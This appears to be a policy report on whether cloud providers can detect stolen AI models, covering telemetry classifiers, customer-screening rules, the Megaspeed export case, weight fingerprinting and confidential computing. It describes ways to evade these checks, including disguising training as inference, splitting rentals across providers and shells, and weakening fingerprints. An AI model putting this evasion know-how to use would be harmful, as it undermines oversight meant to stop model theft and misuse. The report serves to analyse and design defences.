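Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop's graphics processor to the B200. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training and wrongly labeled 3.06% of other work as training.

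Training is easy to recognize partly because it involves more arithmetic per token than inference. For each token, the chips do the same computation as in inference, then run a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation and works out how to adjust the weights. The chips then write the adjusted weights to memory in a step called the optimizer update.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the clearest sign of training was the short, deep dip in power caused by updating the model's weights. Inference never changes the weights, so it produces no such dip, whether or not the model is stolen. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with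 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

Both teams also tried to disguise training as inference. In the hardest cases their classifiers caught less than half of the disguised training, although Gargiulo and Kulp restored detection to at least 98% by adding a rule. The disguises in their study slowed training by 28% to 69%. A thief who only wants to run a model needs no disguise, because the classifier would correctly label the work as inference and the provider would not investigate further.

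In simulations, a power meter on a whole data center can detect the once-a-second rhythm of training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) generated artificial power readings and caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise they found hid 13% of runs for a full day but nearly doubled the computing needed to train the model. They warn that some ordinary inference, such as large batch jobs or servers that only process prompts, has a similar rhythm and could set off the alarm.

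A detector that looks for any departure from declared work might be more useful against a stolen model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current an H200 drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used only one chip and a small model of 168 million parameters.

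This method would be hard to use in a commercial cloud. The provider would need a probe on each chip and a recording of each customer's normal work, and might need a new recording whenever the customer changed its software. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. The method also depends on the recorded work being innocent. If a customer ran a stolen model from the first day, the model would be recorded as part of its normal work.

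Other signals have the same limitation. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that a monitor could watch for changes to the weights in memory, and estimate that this check could be ready within three years. The check would reveal training, but it could not distinguish a stolen model from a licensed one during inference, because neither model's weights change. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that a chip's number format can separate training from inference, because some developers already train with low-precision numbers.

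WAVE, a system published in 2026, comes closest to recognizing a model from its physical traces. Rahman and Tajdari report that it tells families of inference work apart with 87% to 93% accuracy. But its detailed measurements make the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which no paying customer would accept, and identifying a family is far less specific than identifying one secret model.

### One thief among 100,000 customers

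Suppose that somebody did build a detector for stolen models. Even a very good one would produce mostly false alarms, because thieves are so rare. The calculation is short:

*share of flagged customers who are thieves = thieves flagged ÷ (thieves flagged + innocent customers flagged)*

If a provider had 100,000 ordinary inference customers and one thief, a detector that always flagged the thief and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would also flag 1,000 innocent customers. The chance that any given flagged customer was the thief would be 1 in 1,001. At four hours per investigation, the provider would spend about 4,000 hours, or two years of one employee's time, looking for one thief. Most providers would do the same work without having a thief to find.

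A 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. At Rahman and Tajdari's rate of 3.06%, the provider would flag 3,060 innocent customers, and that rate is for the easier task of separating training from other work. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high for classifying frontier training, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse because the detector checks every few seconds, and each check can produce a false alarm. If 100,000 chips each set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the provider would receive about 270,000 a day. That estimate is uncertain because the test produced only one false alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean 2,700 a day.

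For training, the provider can rule out nearly all customers by size before it uses a detector. The table shows how this affects false alarms. The customer numbers are invented, and each row assumes one offender in the group, whom the detector always flags.

| Customers the provider checks | Innocent customers | Innocent customers flagged at 1% | Chance that a flagged customer is the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
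| Everyone running inference | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Anyone renting at least 64 recent chips | 2,000 | 20 | about 5% |
| Anyone renting at least 10,000 linked chips | 20 | 0.2 | about 83% |

A provider with 20 customers in the largest size category hardly needs a detector, since its staff could call all 20 and ask what they are training. Screening the customers in the middle row also looks manageable, but it could catch the thief only if the thief rents at least 64 chips from that provider, and a single copy of the assumed model needs just eight B300s.

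Adjusting the detector doesn't solve this. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, to avoid bothering legitimate customers, while a regulator would probably prefer to accept more false alarms. Demanding stronger evidence also lets more offenders through, but the provider has an obvious reason to demand it anyway, because it loses business when it harasses customers.

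### Rules written with training in mind

The main proposals for screening cloud customers date from 2023 and 2024, when governments worried mostly about who might train a dangerous model. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out large amounts of computing power should identify their customers much as banks do. The following year, Heim and colleagues developed this into a process in which a provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. The provider then checks the identity of anyone who asks for that hardware, collects a declaration of intended use, and compares the declaration with signals from the machines. A customer renting two servers for inference would not enter this process.

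The US government proposed a similar rule on 29 January 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal followed a January 2021 executive order that told the Commerce Department to make American infrastructure providers verify their foreign customers. Providers would have had to run customer identification programs, which the Bureau compared to know-your-customer checks in other industries. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that the requirement would also have covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The Commerce Secretary could have exempted some providers and imposed special conditions on customers from certain countries.

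The proposal's AI reporting duty applied only to training. An American cloud provider would have had to report a foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in malicious hacking. If a foreign intelligence service had rented 16 chips from the provider to hack with a stolen model, the provider would have had to check the customer's identity but would have had no training to report. Neither duty would have applied if the service had rented from an independent Malaysian neocloud.

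The industry group i2Coalition wanted an even lighter reporting duty. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would spare providers from inspecting confidential work, and most customers would presumably answer honestly, but it would not stop a spy, who would lie on the form.

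The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a text from March 2025. The AI reporting duty came from President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks still have their legal basis in the 2021 order.

### The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales

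A later rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), does mention inference. Under it, officials review proposed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, whereas they previously presumed they would refuse them.

To apply for such a license, an exporter must give BIS a description of the Chinese buyer's customer checks. If the buyer will rent out the chips, the exporter must also list every intended remote customer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. This applies to rentals of any size, so the list must include even a Russian company renting one server. The rule also requires the buyer's data center to "manage and limit" rented access for both training and inference. No military or military-intelligence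 user may have remote access to the chips for any purpose.

These conditions come much closer to covering a stolen model than the 2024 proposal did, but they have gaps. They apply to chips exported from the United States to China and Macau, not to chips that a Thai operator already owns. They also depend on a Chinese company to turn away its own country's intelligence services. And the clauses about models restrict only weights "trained on the AI commodities", so they would not cover a stolen model that an American company had trained on its own machines.

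BIS could attach the same conditions to licenses in third countries. An operator in Malaysia or Thailand that needed a license for new chips would then have to name even its smallest customers from the eight countries. The November 2026 rule does not require this, and small rentals fall below its limit.

### Screening inference by volume

Supporters of wider screening reasonably argue that the amount of inference matters even if the provider cannot tell which model is running. Heim and colleagues note that computing power determines how many copies of a model a customer can run and how fast those copies work. A thief with 600 chips can do far more damage than one with eight, so a provider could ask every customer renting more than a certain number of chips to explain how it uses them.

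This kind of check would take little work, because the provider only has to multiply chips by hours from its billing records. It doesn't need power meters, which are more useful when a regulator distrusts the provider itself, and even then their readings may be inconclusive. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated an upper limit on how much hidden computing a power reading would allow. In their work on detecting training, they concede that such limits are weak against a dishonest operator.

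A threshold of 64 recent chips would catch the national public service described earlier, and a thousand agents at the upper estimate of 608 chips. It would miss a thousand agents at the lower estimate of 24 chips, as well as the analyst team, which needs far fewer than 64. It would also miss the 608 chips if the thief spread them over 20 providers, since each would supply only about 30.

Providers could close this gap by pooling their records in a shared registry that adds up each customer's rentals. Heim and colleagues proposed a secure exchange like this to catch people who split a training run among several providers, though they thought splitting was difficult anyway. A new generation of models needs roughly ten times as much computing power as the last, so if governments set a threshold just above today's models, a developer training a next-generation model would need more than ten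 providers to stay below it. Few companies have that many chips to rent, and the parts of the run would still have to work together.

Neither obstacle exists for inference. Hundreds of companies can supply four servers, and copies of a model don't have to communicate. A registry would therefore depend almost entirely on names. It would count the 608 chips together only if it could link all 20 rentals to the same customer or owner, and false names would prevent that. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that many apparently separate cloud customers might be working for one actor, but with 100,000 customers there are far too many combinations to investigate.

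Physical signals can help connect the parts of a split training run. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that authorities could detect such a run if every provider could recognize training on its own machines. The argument does not apply to a stolen model, because every provider would have to recognize that particular model.

Pooled records would probably be most useful after somebody had discovered a theft. The developer would know the size of the stolen file and might know roughly when it was taken. Investigators could then look for customers who had rented enough memory to run the model after that date and loaded a file of about that size. Many innocent companies would match, but far fewer than 100,000, so investigators could justify spending days on each one instead of hours. Such a search would require providers to keep detailed records for months or years, including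 those of customers they have no reason to suspect.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

Those records are sensitive even without customer data, because they would show how much computing power a company was buying and when, which its competitors would want to know. Heim and colleagues also warn that competition law might prevent rival cloud companies from sharing such information. European courts have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States, so an American registry that included European customers would face a similar challenge.

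Foreign customers might reasonably fear that governments would use the registry for other purposes. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that a provider could report each customer to the government of the allied country where that customer is based, and that government could then share limited information with Washington. This would probably ease the privacy problem, but it would slow any search across several countries, such as one for scattered copies.

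The cost of screening would fall hardest on small providers, because large cloud companies already employ compliance staff and can spread the expense over many customers. Some neoclouds might give up the business, leaving more of the market to a few big companies. That would reduce competition, but it would also give a thief fewer places to rent from. Other neoclouds might move to a country with no screening rules and take their customers with them. Heim and colleagues warn that if only one country adopts rules, the riskiest projects would be pushed toward the places with the least scrutiny.

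These objections are strongest against monitoring every inference customer, because the provider would investigate at least a thousand innocent companies for each thief. They are much weaker against asking anyone who rents hundreds of advanced chips for proof of identity and a short explanation. There are few such customers, and they spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month or more, so a few hours of paperwork would hardly drive them away.

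## Can a data center tell who its real customer is?

A data center often can't tell who its real customer is. It can check the registration, directors and shareholders of the company that signs the contract, but that company may be renting on someone else's behalf or be funded by someone else. Counting chips is the most promising way to screen inference customers, but it works only if the provider knows who the chips are for.

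### The parties between a chip and its user

Nvidia sells few of its data center chips directly to the people who use them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes a network of distributors, server makers, cloud providers and regional partners between Nvidia and those users. The table lists the main roles, but one company can fill several. Amazon, for example, owns servers, runs data centers and deals with customers itself.

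| Party | What it knows about the user | What it must check | Reason to look, or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Which server makers and cloud partners buy its chips | Who owns and controls its buyers, and whether their plans require a license | Depends on American goodwill, but earns money on every order |
| Server maker | Who ordered the machines and where they went | The same, for its own buyers | Could lose its supply of chips |
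| Owner of the servers | Which company leases them and how it pays | Its customers' owners, and how much computing power goes to Chinese companies | Needs future chips, but has loans to repay |
| Colocation landlord, which rents out space, power and cooling | The tenant's name, power use and visitors | Little, unless it learns of a violation | The rent is the same whoever logs in |
| Neocloud | Accounts, payments and network traffic | The same as the owner, if it runs the data center | Idle chips cost money every hour |
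| Reseller | Who pays it | Little beyond not knowingly supplying a forbidden customer | Profits from volume and has few assets to lose |
| Customer of record, the company named in the contract | Usually who gives it money and instructions | Must not lie to the seller | None, if it is hiding somebody |
| Actual user | What is running and why | Whether it may use the chips | None, if it is a thief |

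Washington has the least power over the companies closest to the user, which know the most about who the user is. Nvidia could not survive long without permission to export, but a small reseller may never apply for an American license, and its owner can open another company if this one gets into trouble.

### A chain of honest contracts

Suppose a Japanese company owns 64 B300s and leases them all to a neocloud in Singapore. The neocloud rents 16 to a reseller in Dubai, which rents eight of those to an engineering contractor in Europe. The contractor wants them for a client, a small research company whose staff will log in and load their own software.

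Every contract in this chain correctly names the next company. The research company has a real director, an office and a bank account, but it gets all its money and instructions from an intelligence service. The Japanese owner, the neocloud and the reseller have never heard of the research company. The contractor knows its name but has no particular reason to ask who pays for its research. As a result, none of them knows who the real customer is, even though nobody has lied.

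Eight B300s can hold one copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier. They come to about 2% of the limit in section 744.24, so the owner would need no license under that section even if it discovered the research company had a Chinese parent. American controls on supplying military-intelligence users might still apply, but the owner can obey them only if it finds out who the user is.

### Ownership and control

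BIS's headquarters test usually gives a clear answer, but a company can depend completely on someone who owns no shares in it. A lender may have the right to seize its equipment, or one customer may have paid in advance for most of its capacity. A customer could also supply the engineers who run the machines.

Megaspeed, the neocloud at the center of the scandal in November 2026, is the best-documented example. It began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). In 2023, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. That November, her company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud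 partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation.

BIS's headquarters rule took effect in the same month that 7Road sold Megaspeed. If 7Road had still owned Megaspeed, Megaspeed would have needed a license for every advanced chip. The timing may be a coincidence, and selling a subsidiary is legal. Nvidia's compliance staff looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it had no Chinese shareholders and that its owner was based outside China.

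As far as anyone has shown, that was correct, but it did little to explain who was behind the company. A New York Times reporter who visited the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed said most of the directors lived in China and most of the clients were Chinese.

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but by November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 800 times that amount. Thairath Online reports that it imported around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

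Much of the money may have come from Alibaba. Cheong and Liang's *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba company in Singapore, on 18 June 2024. Apex would have a claim on those assets if Speedmatrix broke certain obligations. Speedmatrix began receiving restricted Nvidia servers later that month. According to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026), a source told Reuters that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity.

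The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), citing internal records that Reuters reviewed, lists a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 Blackwell "modules", or about $3.4 million each. Megaspeed's own order for 249 modules, with their components, came to $940 million, or about $3.8 million each. At that price, a module is presumably a rack of 72 chips. If the two kinds of module are similar and Apex paid, its deposit covered about 90% of the hardware's price. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through.

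Alibaba was allowed to rent chips abroad at the time, but American rules introduced in 2023 restricted buying them on a Chinese company's behalf. A customer that pays nearly the whole price in advance, and has a claim on the equipment if the deal fails, looks a lot like a buyer. Lawyers could dispute whether such a deal is still a rental, but someone checking Megaspeed's shareholders would have had no reason to ask.

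### What investigators found

A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. This was suspicious because a company can ship boxed equipment elsewhere after an inspection. American officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to The New York Times. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites several times and reported that all the chips were there. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports did not match its known data centers, but found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

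The Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026) reports that the 110 entries in the company's internal records neither identify the end users nor show hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. No criminal charges against the company had become public by late November 2026.

American investigators have spent about two years on Megaspeed, with site visits, Nvidia's sales records and an interview with its chief executive, and have still not announced who used all the chips. A sales team with a few days to approve a new customer is unlikely to do better. An intelligence service renting eight chips would also leave far fewer traces than Megaspeed, with no billion-dollar deposits or long leases for reporters to find.

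### The stalled listing

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

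Nvidia said less in public. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud within the rules, but did not explain why Megaspeed had stopped ordering. It is also unclear whether the "no sell" list prevented indirect sales. The records seen by Reuters include an $804 million order for Nvidia racks, placed with the server maker Aivres and dated July 2025. The order may never have been filled, since Shilov reports in Tom's Hardware that Megaspeed had stopped buying by mid-2025.

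The government took much longer than Nvidia to blacklist Megaspeed. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the company in October 2025, but it stayed off the Entity List for another 13 months. Officials and reporters explain the delay differently. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause in Commerce's inquiry to the Justice Department. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the pause came after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that Commerce held up the listing for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for it. According to a Taiwanese report, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), Commerce officials deny that anyone senior interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

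A data center can often identify the company that signs its contract, but it may not be able to tell who uses the computing power. It can check registration documents, ownership records and payment details. A customer can get around these checks by renting through a shell company or a reseller, which may have valid documents of its own. Requiring resellers to identify their customers would help, but the data center would still depend on the accuracy of what they report.

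Hours after his return, on 23 November, Commerce moved to add seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, its Thai company, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex. By default, BIS will refuse licenses to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

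Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop chip sales to Megaspeed, because BIS left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made products. BIS replied that existing rules already cover advanced chips made abroad, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing does not by itself forbid Megaspeed from renting out machines it already has. It also applies to named companies, which makes it weak against new ones. Megaspeed itself was a young company when it became Nvidia's biggest customer in the region.

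### Other chains

ByteDance's B200s in Malaysia came through a similar chain. Aolani, the local operator, was to buy them from Aivres for about $2.5 billion, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. A company that orders equipment worth 25 times what it already runs is probably relying heavily on its customer's commitment. Data centers are ordinarily financed this way, so the order isn't proof of anything, but it gives the seller a good reason to ask who the customer is.

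Aivres also supplied Megaspeed and the Indonesian data center that leased chips to INF Tech, which puts it near the top of three of the best-known supply chains. Aivres is the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in California.

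In another case, American prosecutors allege that people selling Supermicro servers diverted machines bound for Southeast Asia to customers in China. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, if Nvidia could not detect this, it could hardly police chips shipped directly to China. The alleged scheme involved selling servers rather than renting out computing power, but a seller, like a data center, may not know who is behind its direct customer.

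### What banks can teach data centers

Banks have dealt with hidden customers for decades. When a New York bank handles dollar payments for a foreign bank, it knows the foreign bank but often very little about that bank's customers. International standards do not generally require the New York bank to check each of those customers, but it must judge whether the foreign bank screens them properly and watch for suspicious payments.

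Decades of such rules have produced many reports but intercepted little money. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate is old and rough, and it leaves out criminals whom the rules deterred. It still suggests that customer checks will not catch most well-hidden renters of chips.

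**Beneficial-ownership registers** record the people who own or control a company, whether directly or through other companies. They would make it harder to hide behind a shell company, but many systems start from shareholdings. American banks, for example, must identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, plus one person who controls it. Megaspeed's entry would presumably have named Tan, but it would not have shown Alibaba's deposits. Registers of secured loans may be more useful here, since reporters found Speedmatrix's pledge to Apex in corporate records.

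A register also depends on somebody checking the entries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to its new federal database.

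**Duties in contracts** would require each company to question its customer and to make that customer question the next one. The five-company example has four contracts, so if each check worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real figure would be lower, because a thief can look for a chain with a careless company in it. A better contract would forbid subletting without the owner's consent and make the final user identify itself directly to the owner. Licenses for selling H200s to China already require exporters to list certain remote customers. Resellers would object, with some reason, because an owner that knows their customers could take their business.

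Audits are better at finding missing hardware than hidden users, because counting chips doesn't show who is logged in. Even the count may be out of date within a week. Tom's Hardware describes smugglers removing accelerators from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers to pass audits. An auditor looking for the real customer should examine payments and loans as well as machines. In Megaspeed's case, that would have led to Alibaba fairly quickly. But auditing a customer who rents eight chips could easily cost more than the operator's profit on the rental.

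**Liability for willful blindness** gives companies a reason to question their customers. Under BIS guidance quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's letter, "self-blinding" does not protect a company and would count against it. But a fine deters a company only if it thinks it might get caught. At $10.85 an hour each, eight B300s bring in about $760,000 a year. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or about $1.5 million in this case. If the chance of discovery were, say, 2%, the expected fine would be at most about $30,000, and a proper investigation of the customer could easily cost that much.

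Banks changed their behavior when penalties became much larger. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A neocloud might fear losing its supply of Nvidia chips even more than a proportionally large fine, and the US government can cut off that supply by adding the company to the Entity List. But tough penalties also make companies drop honest customers who are expensive to check. The number of active correspondent relationships between banks fell by about a fifth from 2011 to 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, partly because banks feared penalties. Neoclouds would probably turn away small foreign startups and universities too, while still renting eight chips to a front company with tidy accounts.

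## Can a renter hide which model is running?

A renter can usually hide which model is running. Owners of ordinary rented servers could often recognize a stolen model if they looked and had something from the developer to compare it with, but they rarely look. A renter can also use confidential computing, a protection built into recent chips that keeps the owner from reading the model.

### What the owner of an ordinary server could check

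A server needs a model's weights in readable form to run the model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that the weights, questions and answers all sit unencrypted in an ordinary server's memory, where anyone who controls the underlying software can read them. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the customer's program has to decrypt the weights before using them. Reading memory is easiest on a virtual machine, where the server owner's software runs underneath the customer's. On a bare-metal server, the owner would have to read the memory through the hardware, and the customer might notice.

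The easiest test is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files always have the same hash, and a developer could circulate the hash of its weights without revealing anything about them. But changing even one weight gives a different hash, so the test fails if the thief has fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) or rounded the weights to fit on fewer chips. Many thieves would do one or the other for ordinary engineering reasons.

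Fingerprinting looks for patterns that survive such changes. Each layer of a model contains large tables of weights, and numbers called singular values describe how strongly each table stretches its inputs in different directions. Fine-tuning barely changes these values. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 with Tulu 3, which another team made by training Llama 3.1 further, and found that their patterns nearly matched. The older Llama 2 looked clearly different. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar summary also stayed stable when engineers rounded the weights or pruned the model by cutting parts out of it.

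The broadest comparison of these methods is LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 models introduced in *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (2025). The two tests that read the weights directly distinguished a model's descendants from unrelated models almost perfectly. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the better one caught 99.2% of descendants. Both took less than a minute on four 7-billion-parameter models, using two gaming cards. If the time grows in proportion to size, testing the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier would take about an hour on the same cards.

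Heavier changes are harder to see through. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, found that two simpler weight comparisons missed 6% to 8% of related models, and that one of them lost almost all resemblance after pruning. Their own method runs the suspect model on 200 test texts and records how the numbers inside it change from layer to layer. One of its three measurements is:

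*relative change at a layer = size of the change the layer makes ÷ size of the numbers it received*

The other two record how this ratio differs from the previous layer's and how far the numbers have moved since the start. The method counts two models as related if their records are similar enough. It correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs it was tested on.

Finding no errors in 672 pairs is a very good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.4%, or 400 innocent customers out of 100,000. An owner could resolve those cases much more easily than alarms from a power meter, because the developer could compare the suspect weights with its own. The stolen model's secrecy also helps, because a closed model should have no lawful descendants outside its developer's own network and partners, whereas a fingerprint of Llama would match thousands.

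Neither LeafBench nor Tang and colleagues tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a model over a hundred times larger. The tests would probably also miss a new model that a thief trained from scratch by distilling the stolen one, although this requires a full training run. Tang and colleagues explain that a descendant keeps its ancestor's traits because somebody modified the original weights instead of starting again.

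### Recognizing the model from its answers

Tests that use only a model's answers are much weaker. Given one descendant and one unrelated model, the best of the four in LeafBench would rank the descendant higher 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four caught more than 36% of descendants. On fine-tuned models, three of them did little better than chance. Answers are a poor way to identify a model because they vary with the instructions it receives and with the randomness in how it picks words.

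A developer can improve its chances of identifying its model by planting a response in it, such as the one to a secret passphrase that Banerjee described. In *KinGuard* (2026), a short round of ordinary fine-tuning erased one kind of planted response completely and made another unreliable, while the paper's own kind held up better. Even if the thief keeps the model private, the owner of an ordinary server could copy the weights and try the passphrase on the copy.

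These results come mostly from tests against ordinary modifications. But researchers have shown that a determined opponent can weaken many fingerprints, especially those based on the model's answers, while leaving the model almost as useful.

### Why owners rarely look

Cloud customers pay partly for privacy. Amazon's service terms for its Nitro servers promise that its staff have no access to customers' data, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), and an outside firm has checked the design. A company that broke such a promise to look for stolen models would risk lawsuits and lose customers who keep secrets on its machines. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act also generally stops cloud companies from handing over the contents of customers' files unless there is a warrant or another exception applies. European data protection law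 lets a provider process personal data in those files only on the customer's instructions.

An owner that did look would still need a hash or fingerprint from the victim to compare the model with. The victim could supply one only if it knew about the theft or had prepared for that possibility. Sharing a fingerprint reveals little about the model. For a model with 93 layers, like Kimi K3, the fingerprint designed by Tang and colleagues contains 55,800 numbers and takes up about 220 kilobytes, far too little to rebuild the weights. It does reveal how many layers the model has, which some developers keep secret.

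The owner also needs the 200 test texts, and the method assumes that the thief doesn't know them. Keeping them secret would be difficult if the owner sent them to hundreds of neoclouds, one of which might be renting computing power to the thief. Fingerprints based only on a model's weights avoid this problem because they need no test texts, but the simpler ones are less reliable after heavy changes to the model.

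Large internet companies already do a similar kind of search when they compare uploaded photos with shared lists of hashes to find known images of child abuse. Those lists work because a trusted organization maintains them, the images are illegal for anyone to hold, and users agree to the scanning. AI developers could set up a similar list for stolen weights, but only companies that wanted to cooperate would use it unless governments made using it a condition of buying chips.

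### How confidential computing hides a model

On a server with confidential computing, the hardware prevents the owner from running any of these checks. Suppose a customer rents eight B300s and wants to load an encrypted model.

The customer's software starts inside a protected virtual machine. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the owner's software never receives. An owner who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

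The accelerators then start in a protected mode of their own. The processor and the accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another, including traffic between accelerators. The accelerators decrypt the weights only inside their own memory, which the owner's software cannot read. The protected mode also turns off debugging tools that could reveal what a program is doing.

Before sending any secrets, the customer uses attestation to check that the machine is protected. Each accelerator has a private signing key, fused into it at the factory, which no software can read. It uses the key to sign a report on its identity and settings, and the main processor supplies a signed measurement of the software that started on it. The customer, or a service it trusts, compares both with known good values. Nvidia runs such a service, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow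 You Down*.

If the reports match, the customer's key server sends the decryption key into the protected machine. The weights, which were stored encrypted on the owner's disk, can then be loaded onto the accelerators. This check normally happens only when the machine starts, so it doesn't slow down later answers.

The attestation report doesn't have to identify which model will run, because it covers the software present at startup and the customer can load the weights afterward. A customer can choose to disclose its model, but a thief would not. As an example of disclosure, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure publishes a policy naming the approved versions of a model for one of its protected services.

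### What the protection costs

Confidential computing slows inference only slightly if the software suits it. The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the many small commands the processor sends to the accelerators and the data the accelerators exchange.

| Measured by | Hardware and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4% to 8% |
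| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, MiniMax M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3 (8 billion), standard software | 34% to 39% |
| NVIDIA | B300s, Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | 1% to 7.5% |

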